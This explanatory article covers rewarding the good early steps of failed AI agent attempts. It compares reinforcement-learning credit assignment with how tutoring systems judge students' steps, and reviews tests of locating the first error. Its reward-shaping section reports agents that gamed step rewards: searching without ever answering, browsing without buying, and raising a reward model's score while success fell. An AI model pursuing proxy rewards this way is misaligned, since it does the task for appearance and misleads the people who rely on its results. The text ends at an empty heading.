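# Whether rewarding the early steps of failed attempts teaches AI agents the wrong things

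## What does it mean to reward part of a failed attempt?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as opening a file, running a command or clicking a link, and reading the result of each action before taking the next. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a large number of tasks, a program checks each result, and training makes the behaviour that led to good results more likely. A long task can take a hundred actions or more, and much of a failed attempt may be good work. Several training methods from 2025 and 2026 try to reward that good part, though it is not obvious that they should.

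In an invented example, a coding agent has to fix a bug that makes some invoices from a shop's billing program one cent too high. The agent searches the code for the word "invoice" (step 1), opens the file that adds up the totals (step 2) and writes a short script that reproduces the error (step 3). It concludes that the program wrongly applies the discount before the tax instead of after it (step 4). It edits the file accordingly (step 5), runs the project's tests and sees two of them fail (step 6), adjusts the edit (step 7) and submits the result, which fails the final tests. The real fault was a rounding rule in a second file that the agent never opened.

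The *trajectory* is the full sequence of the agent's actions and the environment's responses. A *prefix* is the part from the start up to a chosen step, and the *suffix* is the rest. Most programmers would find the prefix ending at step 3 useful, since it includes a script that reproduces the bug. An *outcome reward* depends only on whether the whole attempt succeeded, so here it is zero. A *process reward* is given for individual steps whatever the final result, so it could reward step 3 but not step 4. *Credit assignment* means deciding how much each step contributed to the result. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, treats it as the main bottleneck in training agents. The same terms apply when a model solves a mathematics problem in writing, except that the steps are lines of argument and there are no responses from an environment.

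### Learning from outcomes alone

Much of the work on prefixes starts from a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. The model attempts the same task several times, 64 times per question in the original experiments. Each attempt then gets a score relative to the others:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

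Here G is the number of attempts in the group, r_i is the reward of attempt i, and t counts the tokens, the word fragments a model writes in. The result is the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action did than the average. Training raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers it for actions with a negative one. The right-hand side of the formula does not contain t, so every token of an attempt, and therefore every step, gets the same advantage. Some versions, including the one in Zhang's survey, leave out the division by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the advantages but not their sign.

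Suppose the billing agent makes four attempts and succeeds once. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43.

| Attempt | What the agent does | Outcome reward | Advantage of every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Happens to open the rounding file first and fixes the rule | 1 | +1.73 |
| B | Reproduces the bug, then blames the discount | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | Reproduces the bug, finds the rounding rule, mistypes the fix | 0 | −0.58 |
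| D | Edits the first file it finds without reading it | 0 | −0.58 |

Training now discourages the careful reproduction of the bug in B and C exactly as much as the careless edit in D, although C was one character away from success. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, describe this as a loss of exploration, because the update pulls the model towards the one approach that happened to work and away from others that could have worked with a better ending. They also describe a conflict when a failure and a success begin with the same steps, because training on the success encourages those steps while training on the failure discourages them. If all four billing attempts had opened identically and run to the same length, the pushes on that opening would have cancelled out, since the advantages in a group sum to zero. This is arguably fair, because a step common to all the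 attempts cannot explain why one of them did better, but it means the model learns nothing about the opening from the group.

This crude method's mistakes tend to average out over many groups. If reproducing a bug helps, attempts that do it will succeed more often than those that don't, and the step's average advantage will be positive. So the outcome reward is more noisy than wrong, but it can be very noisy in long attempts. Zhang roughly estimates that the signal per action, relative to the noise, is about a hundred times lower in an attempt with 100 turns than in a problem with a single turn.

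Averaging over a group doesn't help when every attempt fails, because all the rewards are zero, so every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that the usual training charts look normal while this happens. An agent that succeeds with probability p fails in all G independent attempts with probability (1 − p)^G. For the billing agent, with a one-in-four chance of success and four attempts, that is 32%. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that with 16 attempts, every attempt fails in 18.5% of groups when the success rate is 10%, and in 2.8% when it is 20%.

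More attempts therefore fix the problem on tasks that the agent can sometimes do. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) points out that on tasks the agent never solves, no method of choosing which tasks to sample will produce a learning signal. Tasks that an agent almost never solves are common. In *FailForge* (Lv, E and colleagues, 2026), a capable model attempted 2,401 programming tasks five times each and failed all five attempts on 832 of them. Five more attempts at each of those 832 solved only a small portion. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between a model's performance and the share of problems on which all its attempts failed. But weaker models fail more often anyway, so the correlation alone does not show that the missing signal held them back.

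### Crediting the steps before the error

The obvious remedy is to score the parts of a failed attempt separately. A person or a model reads the attempt and marks the first wrong step, the *first error*. The steps before it form the *good prefix*, which made up about a third of the attempt on average in the failed mathematics answers that Liu and colleagues examined. Their method gives a correct attempt a reward of 1. In a failed attempt, it gives the good prefix, or an opening part of it, a smaller reward α and gives the rest nothing. It then subtracts the group's average.

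For example, suppose all four attempts fail, the good prefix is half of each attempt, and α is 0.5. The average reward per attempt is 0.25, so the steps in each prefix get an advantage of +0.25 and the steps after it get −0.25. The model would learn nothing from this group under the outcome reward, but now training pushes it to keep the prefixes and change the steps that follow.

At the scale of training, a model has to score the steps. A model trained to do this is called a *process reward model*, or PRM, but researchers use the name for two different things. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a PRM estimates whether a prefix contains a logical error, and any continuation of a wrong prefix is wrong by definition. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025), a PRM predicts how much reward the agent will collect after an action. Opening the totals file in step 2 of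 the billing case was not an error, yet it may have lowered the agent's chances by fixing its attention on the wrong place. The edit in step 5 was an error, but an agent that ran the tests and undid the edit would have lost little. Agents that act in an environment can often repair such damage, whereas a false line in a written proof spoils whatever rests on it, so being correct so far is a less reliable guide to success for agents than for proofs.

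This bears on the first doubt about prefix credit, that nobody may know where the good part ends. In the billing trajectory, a reader looking for visible trouble will pick step 6, where the tests fail, but the first false statement is in step 4. A programmer who knows the answer might say the agent failed because it never opened the second file, an omission that doesn't correspond to any step. Lv and colleagues describe the same pattern in real coding runs, where an agent passes over some relevant code early on and its patch later fails, but no single step looks clearly wrong.

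Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested such marks directly in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They restarted a coding agent many times from points within 47 of its own failed runs and measured how often it then succeeded, which they call the *prefix value*. Four AI judges had marked what they took to be the first mistake in these runs. At 66% of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success did not drop. A method that relied on these marks would often cut a trajectory at a step that had not hurt the agent's chances.

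The second doubt would remain even if every mark were right. Credit that does not depend on success may reinforce behaviour that never leads to success. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, report what happened when they rewarded the turns before the first error in three environments:

- In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores whose steps follow a natural order, success rose by 3.2 points over their baseline.
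- In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the task score fell by 42 points, because correct browsing earned credit without a purchase.
- In Search-R1, where the agent looks up facts to answer a question, success fell to zero. Searching paid and answering did not, and in 96% of attempts the agent never gave an answer.

Chen and colleagues ran these trials under earlier protocols and use them to motivate a different method, so the exact effect sizes deserve caution. But a detail of protocol can hardly explain a collapse to zero. Choudhury saw a milder case in ALFWorld with a learned PRM, where the model's score for the agent kept rising while the agent's success rate fell from 82% to 70%.

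### Three uses of a failed prefix

Developers use the early steps of a failed attempt in three ways. They reward those steps, train models to imitate them, and restart agents from where they end.

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example text. The usual method for agents trains only on successful attempts and discards failures. In *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025) instead started a smaller agent from evenly spaced points in the failed attempts of a stronger model, GPT-4. When the smaller agent succeeded from a later point but not from an earlier one, they assumed the actions in between were useful and trained it on them. It reached 62% on WebShop, compared with 53.6% for the usual method and 35.6% for GPT-4.

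Plain imitation can't penalize a bad step. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) notes that it trains the model to copy every response in a trajectory, including the weak ones. For coding agents, *SWE-Lego* (2026) keeps faulty steps in the context but doesn't train the model to reproduce them, which improved results by over two points. It finds the faulty steps by searching the terminal's output for error messages, so it would catch a mistyped command but treat the billing agent's wrong diagnosis as a good step.

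To restart from a prefix, developers restore the environment to its state at the end of that prefix and let the agent try again. *CUA-Master* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer. It restores a snapshot of the machine from before the mistake, gives the agent feedback on what went wrong, and keeps only the successful and most efficient branch as training data. *Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026) applies the idea to agents that search for evidence. When no attempt in a group earns a full score, the method takes the best one, cuts it after the last search that turned up something new, and samples a new ending. *MedEvo* (2026) combines restarting with imitation. After a model answers a medical question wrongly, it keeps its opening steps, receives a hint, and tries up to five new endings. Training then uses a corrected answer.

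The harm from a misplaced boundary differs among the three uses. Restarting from a bad prefix mostly wastes computing time, because the agent still has to pass the task's own test. It can also do some harm, since old work may keep the agent following the reasoning that failed before, so *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) offers a restarted coding agent its earlier edits as an optional patch that is off at the start. A model trained by imitation copies any errors inside the boundary, but the examples stay fixed during training. Under a reward, the agent keeps producing new attempts and shifts towards whatever earns credit. A small flaw in the rule can therefore grow into a habit, as seems to have happened with the agent that searched and never answered.

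Teachers had to judge unfinished work long before AI agents existed. Before a student reaches the final answer to an equation, a tutor has to decide whether to accept each line, correct it or say nothing. A line can be valid without bringing the student closer to the solution. Computer tutoring systems have assessed students' solutions step by step for about forty years, so their designers have had to define what makes a step good when the outcome isn't yet known. They have also seen how learners behave when individual steps earn approval. The comparison is limited because the author of an exercise normally knows how to solve it, while someone training an agent to repair unfamiliar code may have only the tests to go by.

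## How do tutoring systems judge a single step of a student's solution?

Most computer tutors run two nested loops, as VanLehn describes in *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems*. The outer loop runs once per task to pick the next exercise, and the inner loop runs once per step within that exercise. When the student enters a step, the program can mark it right or wrong, explain an error, offer a hint or update its estimate of what the student has learned. Some teaching programs have no inner loop and mark only the final answer, which gives a student about as much information as an outcome reward gives an agent. Researchers usually reserve the name *intelligent tutoring system* for programs with an inner loop.

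A step is an action in the program's interface that helps to solve the exercise, so entering a line of algebra counts but clicking "Save" doesn't. One line can combine several operations. In VanLehn's example, a student who goes from 2.3x = 42.45 to x = 18.46 has divided, worked out the decimals and rounded them. Designers have to model all three operations if they want the system to explain rounding errors, but they can treat the line as a single operation if they expect students to find those errors themselves.

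What counts as an error is also a design decision. VanLehn calls a step incorrect if the tutor should comment on it to meet its teaching goals. A valid step on a needlessly long route may or may not qualify, and VanLehn leaves that to the course's instructors, who don't always agree. For Sherlock, a program that trained Air Force technicians to find faults in electronic equipment, instructors at two bases classified the same actions differently because they valued time and spare parts differently. Sherlock's messages therefore avoided the word "wrong". A message might say, for example, that an action saved time but raised the cost, and that some experts would do something else. A reward has to be a number, so it can't include that explanation.

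### Four ways to recognise a good step

*The Diagnosing Behaviour of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, a review of 40 tutors by van der Bent, Jeuring and Heeren, distinguishes four approaches to diagnosis. They differ in what the program must have stored before it can judge a step correct.

The most common method is *model tracing*, which 26 of the 40 tutors use. The designer writes rules that can solve the exercise in the ways a student might. After each entry, the program works out which rules apply at that point and accepts the entry if one of them produces it. This only works well if the rules are nearly complete, because the program can't distinguish a valid step that no rule produces from a mistake.

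In *example tracing*, an author solves each exercise by hand, perhaps in several ways, and the program compares the student's steps with those solutions. This requires no general theory of the subject, but it requires examples for every exercise. A logic tutor called Deep Thought mines its examples from data instead, and can offer a hint in 80% of cases. But Lodder, Heeren and Jeuring (2016), in *A Domain Reasoner for Propositional Logic*, found that it often had no hint once a student departed from the usual solutions.

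*Constraint-based* tutors store conditions that any good solution must meet. In SQL-Tutor, which teaches students to write database queries, a query asking for movie titles must also name the table that holds the movies. A step counts as right if it violates no condition. The designer doesn't have to foresee every route to the answer, which suits exercises with many solutions. But when a student has met all the conditions so far, the program has little information about what the student should do next. Heeren and Jeuring (2014), in *Feedback services for stepwise exercises*, cite earlier comparisons in which constraint-based tutors are often easier to build, while model tracing makes it easier to guide a student towards a goal.

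*Intention-based* diagnosis is rare, and the review contains only one example, a tutor for the programming language C. The classic system is PROUST, which Lewis Johnson and Elliot Soloway developed in the 1980s to find errors in beginners' Pascal programs. PROUST started from a description of what the program should achieve and a library of standard ways to achieve such goals, called plans. It searched for the combination of plans that best accounted for the student's code and explained the remaining differences as bugs.

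It had to work in that order because the student's plan determines which error the student made. Suppose a program should average the numbers a user enters, with 99999 marking the end of the list, and a student's version wrongly includes the 99999 in the total. If the student meant to stop before adding the marker, the test is in the wrong place. If the student meant to add everything and then take the marker out, a subtraction is missing. Leaving out a step is an error only if the plan needs that step, which also applies to the billing agent that never opened the second file.

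### One diagnosis, check by check

IDEAS is a software framework that several Dutch and international learning environments use to diagnose steps in algebra, logic and programming. Its designers currently use model tracing. For each type of exercise, someone has to supply five things:

- a set of *sound rules*, which never change the solution;
- a set of *buggy rules*, which are stored descriptions of common mistakes, such as rewriting (x + y)² as x² + y²;
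- a strategy that specifies which rules to apply in which order, with alternatives;
- a test of whether two expressions are equivalent;
- a test of whether they are so similar that a student could treat them as the same.

For linear equations, Heeren and Jeuring list 12 rules and 16 buggy rules. The "diagnose" service then compares the student's new expression with the previous one. In the program code, Open Universiteit Nederland's *Ideas.Service.Diagnose* (2014), the checks run in this order when the student hasn't named a rule:

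1. Is the new expression equivalent to the old one? For equations, this means having the same solutions.
2. If it isn't, does a buggy rule lead from the old expression to the new one? If so, the program reports that mistake. If not, it reports an unknown mistake.
3. If the expressions are equivalent, is the new one among the next steps that the strategy allows? Then the step is "expected".
4. Otherwise, is it nearly the same as the old expression? Then it is "similar", and the student has hardly moved.
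5. Otherwise, does some sound rule produce it? Then it is a "detour".
6. If no rule fits, the step is correct but unexplained.

In Heeren and Jeuring's article, the similarity check comes before the strategy check. The order matters only for steps that the strategy calls for but that are so small the result looks unchanged. The code counts these steps as progress, and a programmer notes beside the check that the grain size of some mathematical rules still needs fixing.

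Van der Bent and colleagues illustrate their terms with the equation 5x + 6 = 7x, whose solution is x = 3. Assume that the strategy is to subtract 7x from both sides, combine the terms with x, move the 6 to the right and divide. A student could then get any of six verdicts on the first step:

| The student writes | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 5x + 6 + 7x = 0 | Buggy rule | The student moved 7x to the other side without changing its sign |
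| 5x + 8 = 7x | Unknown mistake | The solution is now 4, and no stored mistake explains the change |
| 5x − 7x + 6 = 0 | Expected | The strategy starts this way |
| 6 + 5x = 7x | Similar | Only the order of the terms has changed |
| 10x + 12 = 14x | Detour | Doubling both sides is valid but not part of the strategy |
| x = 3 | Correct, rule unknown | The solution is right, but no single rule leads to it |

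The last four are all *sound steps*, meaning that each is valid, whether or not it brings the solution nearer. A *detour* is a sound step that does not follow any strategy the tutor has for the problem. The name can mislead, because a detour may be shorter than the expected route. A student who subtracts 5x instead of 7x gets 6 = 7x − 5x, then 6 = 2x, then 3 = x. This takes three steps where the assumed strategy takes four, and it avoids negative numbers, yet the first step gets the same verdict as pointlessly doubling both sides. Because the student may have found a shortcut, Heeren and Jeuring advise designers to word the message carefully. Anyone who turned these verdicts into rewards would need more than the verdict itself to decide how much to reward a detour.

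Buggy rules take more work to write than the short list for linear equations suggests. The logic tutor LogEx, which runs on the same framework, has almost 100 of them. Lodder and colleagues took them from teachers' experience and from records of students' mistakes. Van der Bent and colleagues note that even fractions can require an impractical number of rules. Each rule also covers only a mistake that somebody has noticed.

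### What forty tutors check

The review by van der Bent and colleagues covers tutors that give feedback on single steps and have either run in classrooms or handled data from real students. It identifies eight things that such tutors diagnose:

- correctness;
- difference, which is the distance between the student's step and an expected one, such as the number of edits needed;
- redundancy, meaning that a step is superfluous or too small to matter;
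- the type of error, for example a syntax error;
- common errors, which are the buggy rules;
- the order of the steps;
- preference, where one correct solution is better than another;
- the time taken.

All 40 tutors in the review check whether a step is correct, and most of the other checks depend on that result. Only five check whether a step is redundant, three of them for programming and none for mathematics or physics. One considers how long the student took, on the assumption that a slow answer indicates a hard question. The reviewers suspect that the other tutors don't use time because a student at home may have taken a break.

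The largest differences are between subjects. Of the mathematics tutors, 91% look for common errors, compared with 33% of the programming tutors. Programming tutors more often look for the type of error (87%, compared with 46% in mathematics). Van der Bent and colleagues explain this by the number of possible solutions. A typical school mathematics exercise has one answer and a few ways to reach it, so a modest set of buggy rules can explain many wrong steps. A programming exercise has too many acceptable solutions for it to be feasible to list the likely mistakes. A program can also fail at several levels, from its syntax to its meaning, so it helps the student to know which level is at fault.

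These percentages come from small groups of 11 mathematics tutors and 15 programming tutors, and the reviewers relied on published descriptions, which may leave out some checks. The explanation is still plausible, and it suggests that a catalogue of known mistakes would work poorly for diagnosing coding agents. An agent repairing unfamiliar software can solve the problem or go wrong in far more ways than a student writing a first loop.

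The low figure for redundancy matters even more for prefix credit. Tutor designers have worked mostly on judging whether a step is right, and much less on whether the student needed it. That is reasonable in a short exercise, where an unnecessary line takes a few seconds, but an agent allowed a hundred steps can waste most of them without making an error.

### True equations that nobody needed

Students using Andes, a physics tutor, enter their whole solution, including diagrams, definitions and equations, and the program colours each entry green or red. VanLehn, Lynch and colleagues tested it for five years at the US Naval Academy. In *The Andes Physics Tutoring System*, they point out that "correct" commonly means either that an entry is valid, or that it is valid and also appears in a solution to the problem.

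Andes uses both standards. It accepts a definition only if it appears in a solution. If a student working on a circuit defines a variable for the battery's mass, the entry turns red because the solution doesn't use that mass. For equations, Andes checks only whether they are true. If a problem requires only the forces along the x-axis and the student correctly balances the forces along the y-axis, the equation turns green.

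The designers accepted true but useless equations so that students could practise noticing when they were lost, which they might have to do in an exam. Marking these equations as wrong would keep students on a path to the solution and save them time. VanLehn and colleagues knew of no experiment that compared the two policies. The instructors also considered colouring these equations yellow but, according to VanLehn, decided against it to keep the scheme simple.

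So a student can fill a screen with green entries without getting far, and there is some evidence that students did. The first version of Andes was designed to infer a student's plan from the steps so far and suggest the next step in it. To test this, the team picked 40 moments at which students had asked what to do next, and three physics instructors wrote the hints they would have given. The instructors agreed on the step to suggest in 21 cases, and Andes had suggested the same step in only 3 of them. The instructors thought many of the students had no coherent plan to infer. These students had made a few correct entries, often with a lot of help from Andes, but in no recognisable pattern.

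Forty screens are a small sample, and "no plan" is the instructors' interpretation, but the team trusted that interpretation enough to rebuild the help system. The new version mostly ignores the student's apparent plan and suggests the first missing step in the instructors' plan. This raises a concern about methods that credit good prefixes, because every entry before the request for help could be valid and an experienced teacher would still have told the student to start with something else. The shopping agent that browsed correctly and bought nothing was in a similar position.

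### Right by accident

Tutoring systems can accept a validly derived equation that brings the student no closer to a solution. They can also accept a step that rests on a mistake, because an equivalence test compares results, not reasoning.

Lodder and colleagues give an example from logic. A student has to rewrite the formula ¬((q → p) ∧ p) ∧ q in a standard form, where ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and q → p means "if q, then p". One of De Morgan's laws turns "not (A and B)" into "not A or not B". The student forgets to change "and" to "or" and writes (¬(q → p) ∧ ¬p) ∧ q. This is a classic error, and in most formulas it would change the meaning. In this one it doesn't:

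| p | q | Original formula | Student's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | false |
| true | false | false | false |
| false | true | true | true |
| false | false | false | false |

The original formula reduces to ¬p ∧ q because (q → p) ∧ p is true exactly when p is true. The student's version also reduces to ¬p ∧ q, because ¬(q → p) means "q and not p" and the remaining terms only repeat that.

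Organon, another logic tutor, simply accepts such a step. The more advanced tutor that Lodder and colleagues describe reports that the formula is equivalent but that it can't determine which rule the student used. The student may have combined several valid steps or made one invalid step. Later in the same exercise, the student misapplies De Morgan's law again, this time changing the formula's meaning, and the tutor identifies the mistake. It could have done so the first time, but it searches for buggy rules only after the equivalence test fails.

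The IDEAS code can get round this if the student names the rule behind a step. If neither the named rule nor any other sound rule produces the new formula, the program searches the buggy rules, even though the old and new formulas are equivalent. A student who wrote "De Morgan" next to the faulty line should then get the right diagnosis. LogEx requires a rule name in proofs of equivalence but makes it optional in exercises like this one.

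Andes had the same weakness in a different form. It checks an equation by inserting the known solution values for all the variables and testing whether the two sides balance. Shapiro (2002), in *Analyzing Student Equation Entries in a Computer Tutorial System*, who designed this check, describes a student working on constant acceleration. The correct equation relates the final speed v_f, the initial speed v_i, the acceleration a and the distance s:

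$$v_f^2 - v_i^2 = 2as$$

The student writes a plus sign instead of the minus. If the object starts at rest, v_i is zero, so the sign makes no difference and the tutor marks the equation green. The equation can even be derived from true statements by squaring v_i = 0, doubling the result and adding it to the correct equation. No student would reason like that, so Shapiro suggests that a tutor should ideally require a derivation with some motive behind it, but leaves open how a program could test for one.

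The problem rarely arose in practice. Among 5,766 solutions from the autumn of 2001, Shapiro found only one equation that Andes coloured green but a human grader would have marked wrong. Lodder and colleagues don't give a rate for logic, where coincidences may be more common because each variable has only two values. For a coding agent, the rate would depend on the tests. A wrong change to the billing program passes if the test invoices happen to contain only amounts the rounding rule doesn't affect.

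### Steps the tutor cannot recognise

Every tutoring system eventually receives a step that matches nothing it has stored. VanLehn describes three responses. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor, widely used in American high schools, marks the step as incorrect, on the assumption that it can recognise every correct one. SQL-Tutor marks it as correct, because students sometimes find new solutions. A tutor can also tell the student that it doesn't recognise the step.

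IDEAS can judge steps better than most systems because its equivalence test can confirm that a step is correct even when no rule explains it. It leaves the learning environment to decide whether to accept such a step, because a logic course may restrict students to certain rules. LogEx accepts any correct application of a rule, even one outside its strategy, and restarts the strategy from the student's current step so that it can still give hints.

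A small test with experts gives this leniency some support. Lodder and colleagues asked four logicians and computer scientists to solve six exercises, and LogEx recognised 169 of their 187 steps as part of its strategy. If it had treated the other steps as errors, it would have rejected almost one expert step in ten. In three of the six exercises, the experts found shorter solutions than LogEx did, so strict judging would have penalised some people who could improve on its strategy.

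Andes asks which principle a student wanted to apply when the student asks what is wrong with a red equation and the system doesn't recognise the error. The first version instead found the correct equation most similar to the student's and pointed out the difference, such as a superfluous minus sign. Students made the change and the equation turned green, but they didn't understand why. After an informal look at the logs, VanLehn and colleagues concluded that a few pieces of bad advice were enough to make students stop asking for help, and they adopted a policy of asking rather than guessing. A developer can put the same question to an agent, but the answer comes from the model that made the mistake.

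Many unrecognised steps combine several steps. A student who goes straight from 5x + 6 = 7x to x = 3 has probably done the usual steps mentally. A program could search for a sequence of rules that connects the two lines. With 12 rules and four steps, there are 12⁴ = 20,736 sequences, not counting the different places in an equation where a rule can apply. If any of the steps could also be one of the 16 known mistakes, the number rises to 28⁴, or 614,656. Heeren and Jeuring found that such a search soon becomes too large to be practical.

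Physics students routinely combine steps, so Andes needed a way to handle combined steps. In Shapiro's example of a weight hanging from a string, the ordinary equation mg − T = ma combines eight basic equations. The first version of Andes tried to list every valid combination in advance, but on many straightforward problems the computer crashed before finishing the list.

Shapiro's replacement uses the fact that Andes already has the numerical solution. For a car on a slope of 20 degrees, two of the basic equations are F_x = F cos 250°, which gives the part of the weight that acts along the slope, and F = mg, which gives the weight itself. A student skips both and writes F_x = −mg sin 20°. The program rewrites each equation as a difference that should equal zero and calculates how fast that difference changes with m, g, F and F_x, in that order, near the solution. This yields one list of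 four numbers per equation:

$$A = (0,\ 0,\ 0.342,\ 1) \quad \text{for } F_x = F\cos 250^\circ$$
$$B = (-9.8,\ -2000,\ 1,\ 0) \quad \text{for } F = mg$$
$$S = (3.352,\ 684,\ 0,\ 1) \quad \text{for the student's equation}$$

Since S = A − 0.342 × B, the student's equation combines the two basic ones, and Andes checks off both. The method is approximate and can fail at special values, such as angles of exactly 90 degrees, so Andes has extra checks for those cases.

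Andes's method for working out which steps a student combined into one equation doesn't work when the equation contains mistakes. To explain an incorrect equation, Andes makes a small change, such as replacing a cosine with a sine, and checks whether the result is correct. This can find a wrong sign or a wrong trigonometric function, but not both in the same equation. The method for combined steps also requires a task made of equations with a known solution. When an agent runs a fifty-line script as a single action, nobody has a comparable way to work out which decisions went into it.

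### Stopping at the error

Tutoring systems usually judge a step before the student takes the next one, which gives them an advantage over anyone who reads an agent's failed attempt. Of the six systems VanLehn uses as examples, four give feedback after every step. SQL-Tutor waits until the student submits an answer, and Sherlock waits until the end of the exercise unless an action would endanger the trainee or seriously damage the equipment.

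In the IDEAS code, the diagnosis of a detour includes a new state from which the student can continue. The diagnosis of a buggy rule or an unknown mistake includes no new state, so the exercise stays at the last correct line, and the student can't build further steps on the error before replacing it with a better step.

A tutor for the billing exercise would have objected at step 4, when the agent wrongly blamed the discount. Nobody did, so anyone looking for the mistake has to work back through three more steps, each of which made sense if the discount was at fault.

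## How well can the step where an attempt failed be located?

Researchers usually test how well people and models can find the mistake in a finished attempt by numbering its steps and asking which one contains the first error, if any.

### Finding the first false step in a written solution

Early tests used school mathematics. For *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors*, Daheim, Macina and colleagues (2024) had teachers mark the first wrong step in about 1,000 word-problem solutions written by a language model playing a student. They then gave other models the same task. GPT-3.5 was poor at telling right solutions from wrong ones, scoring 0.59, but seeing a worked solution raised its score to 0.97. The worked solution raised its score for naming the first wrong step only from 0.42 to 0.61, and the best model in the study reached 0.70. ProcessBench then made finding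 the first wrong step a standard test for written mathematical reasoning, and later tests for agents follow the same format.

The models of 2024 are long out of date, but the gap between noticing an error and locating it has outlasted them. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions that three recent models wrote to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. A pair of debating AI models looked for the first false step in every solution, physicists separately did the same for 174 of them, and the lead author settled the disagreements. Eight other models then searched for that step, once without help and once with the correct final answer. In the 107 solutions that contained an error, their answers fell as follows:

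| Where the model placed the first error | Without the answer | With the answer |
|---|---|---|
| On the right step | 26% | 38% |
| Too early | 15% | 11% |
| Too late | 21% | 35% |
| Nowhere | 38% | 17% |

Knowing the answer mostly helped the models notice that something was wrong. In many of the additional cases where they objected, they marked a step after the first mistake, perhaps because they worked backwards from the conclusion. With prefix credit, a late mark leaves false steps in the supposedly good prefix, and training would then reward them.

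The models also relied on the answer when it was false. Yeadon and colleagues gave the models solutions with wrong results and presented those results as the known correct answers. In 177 cases, a model had earlier found the exact first error without help. It dropped its objection in 98 of these cases when shown the false answer, but in only 2 when shown the true one. When a false answer contradicted a sound solution, the models often objected to the solution, and 83% of their new objections were to a step inside the derivation. Even unaltered answer keys can be wrong. Of the 99 questions the team reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically defective.

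People often disagree on the step too. In a pilot with six annotators, pairs agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. So part of the models' low score comes from uncertain labels. On the 19 solutions where the physicists, the debating models and the final label all matched, the models found the step 63% of the time when given the answer and 38% without it.

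A false step also isn't necessarily the reason an attempt failed. Among the 237 solutions, 24 reached the right answer despite an error. In eight, the model had repaired the error or made it while exploring an idea. In seven, the error was in a side remark, and in another seven the result didn't depend on the faulty calculation. Only two had a real gap in the argument. Yeadon and colleagues labelled the first false step rather than the step most responsible for the result, because they expected people to judge responsibility less reliably. Rewarding the useful part of a failed attempt requires that harder judgement of which step was responsible.

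### Reading an agent's record

Researchers do try to judge responsibility for agents' failures, a task they call failure attribution. One test, Who&When, consists of records from systems in which several agents work together, and the task is to name the step where the system made its critical error. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is hard for general models trained to score steps, and even for AgenTracer, which was trained specifically for it.

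Oh and colleagues tried a method that needs no labelled errors. It compares the probability that a model gives an action after reinforcement learning with the probability that an earlier version of the model gives the same action:

$$A(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{earlier}}(a \mid s)}$$

Here s is the situation, a the action and β a constant from training. If training has reached the best policy for its objective, this quantity equals the advantage of the action. The method selects the step with the lowest score as the point of failure, which is roughly the step that training has made the model least likely to take. It performed nearly as well as AgenTracer on one of the two parts of Who&When. But, as Oh and colleagues acknowledge, people outside the developer can't easily check how close a released model is to the best policy.

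The most detailed set of human labels is Traverse, which Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, built from 1,423 runs in software repair, terminal work and biological data analysis. Their annotators counted a step as an error if it met three conditions:

- It was a decision the agent committed to, in thought or action, and not merely a passive look at the environment.
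- It was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time.
- It led away from any path that could still solve the task.

Two annotators read each run separately. Their agreement on which step failed had a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A third annotator resolved disagreements, and the team discarded the few runs still in dispute.

Six AI judges did much worse. The table gives the share of failed runs in which each judge named the annotators' step or came within three steps of it:

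| Judge | Software, exact | Software, within 3 | Terminal, exact | Terminal, within 3 | Biology, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27% | 46% | 30% | 53% | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 49% | 32% | 54% | 63% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19% | 32% | 23% | 40% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 31% | 28% | 47% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12% | 31% | 32% | 54% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7% | 17% | 25% | 42% | 39% |

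The biology runs averaged about 10 steps, compared with about 30 in the other two areas, which probably explains much of the difference. Some of the misses occurred because the judge detected no error at all. Claude Opus 4.6 detected only 32% of the failed software runs, so it could have located the error in at most 32% of them. GPT-5.5 detected 82%, but about two in five of the software runs it called faulty were fine. A training system already has a record of which attempts failed and could give it to the judge, but the physics experiment suggests that this would improve detection more than location.

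Rahman and colleagues trained a small model called Scout on labelled runs and report that it locates errors better than the much larger judges. Scout's reward multiplies the share of correct steps it approves by the share of wrong steps it rejects. Most steps in a run are correct, so a judge that approves every step is usually right, but it earns zero under this reward. Averaging the two shares would give it 0.5. When Scout chose among several runs by an agent, success on a set of terminal tasks rose from 82% to 90%. Choosing a run only requires telling good runs from bad ones, so this gain is little evidence that Scout can locate errors.

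All these scores cover only failures with an identifiable first error. Annotators found no single turning point in about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues analysed, and the team excluded those runs from the first-error analysis. The judges therefore struggled even with the clearer cases.

### Searching by halves

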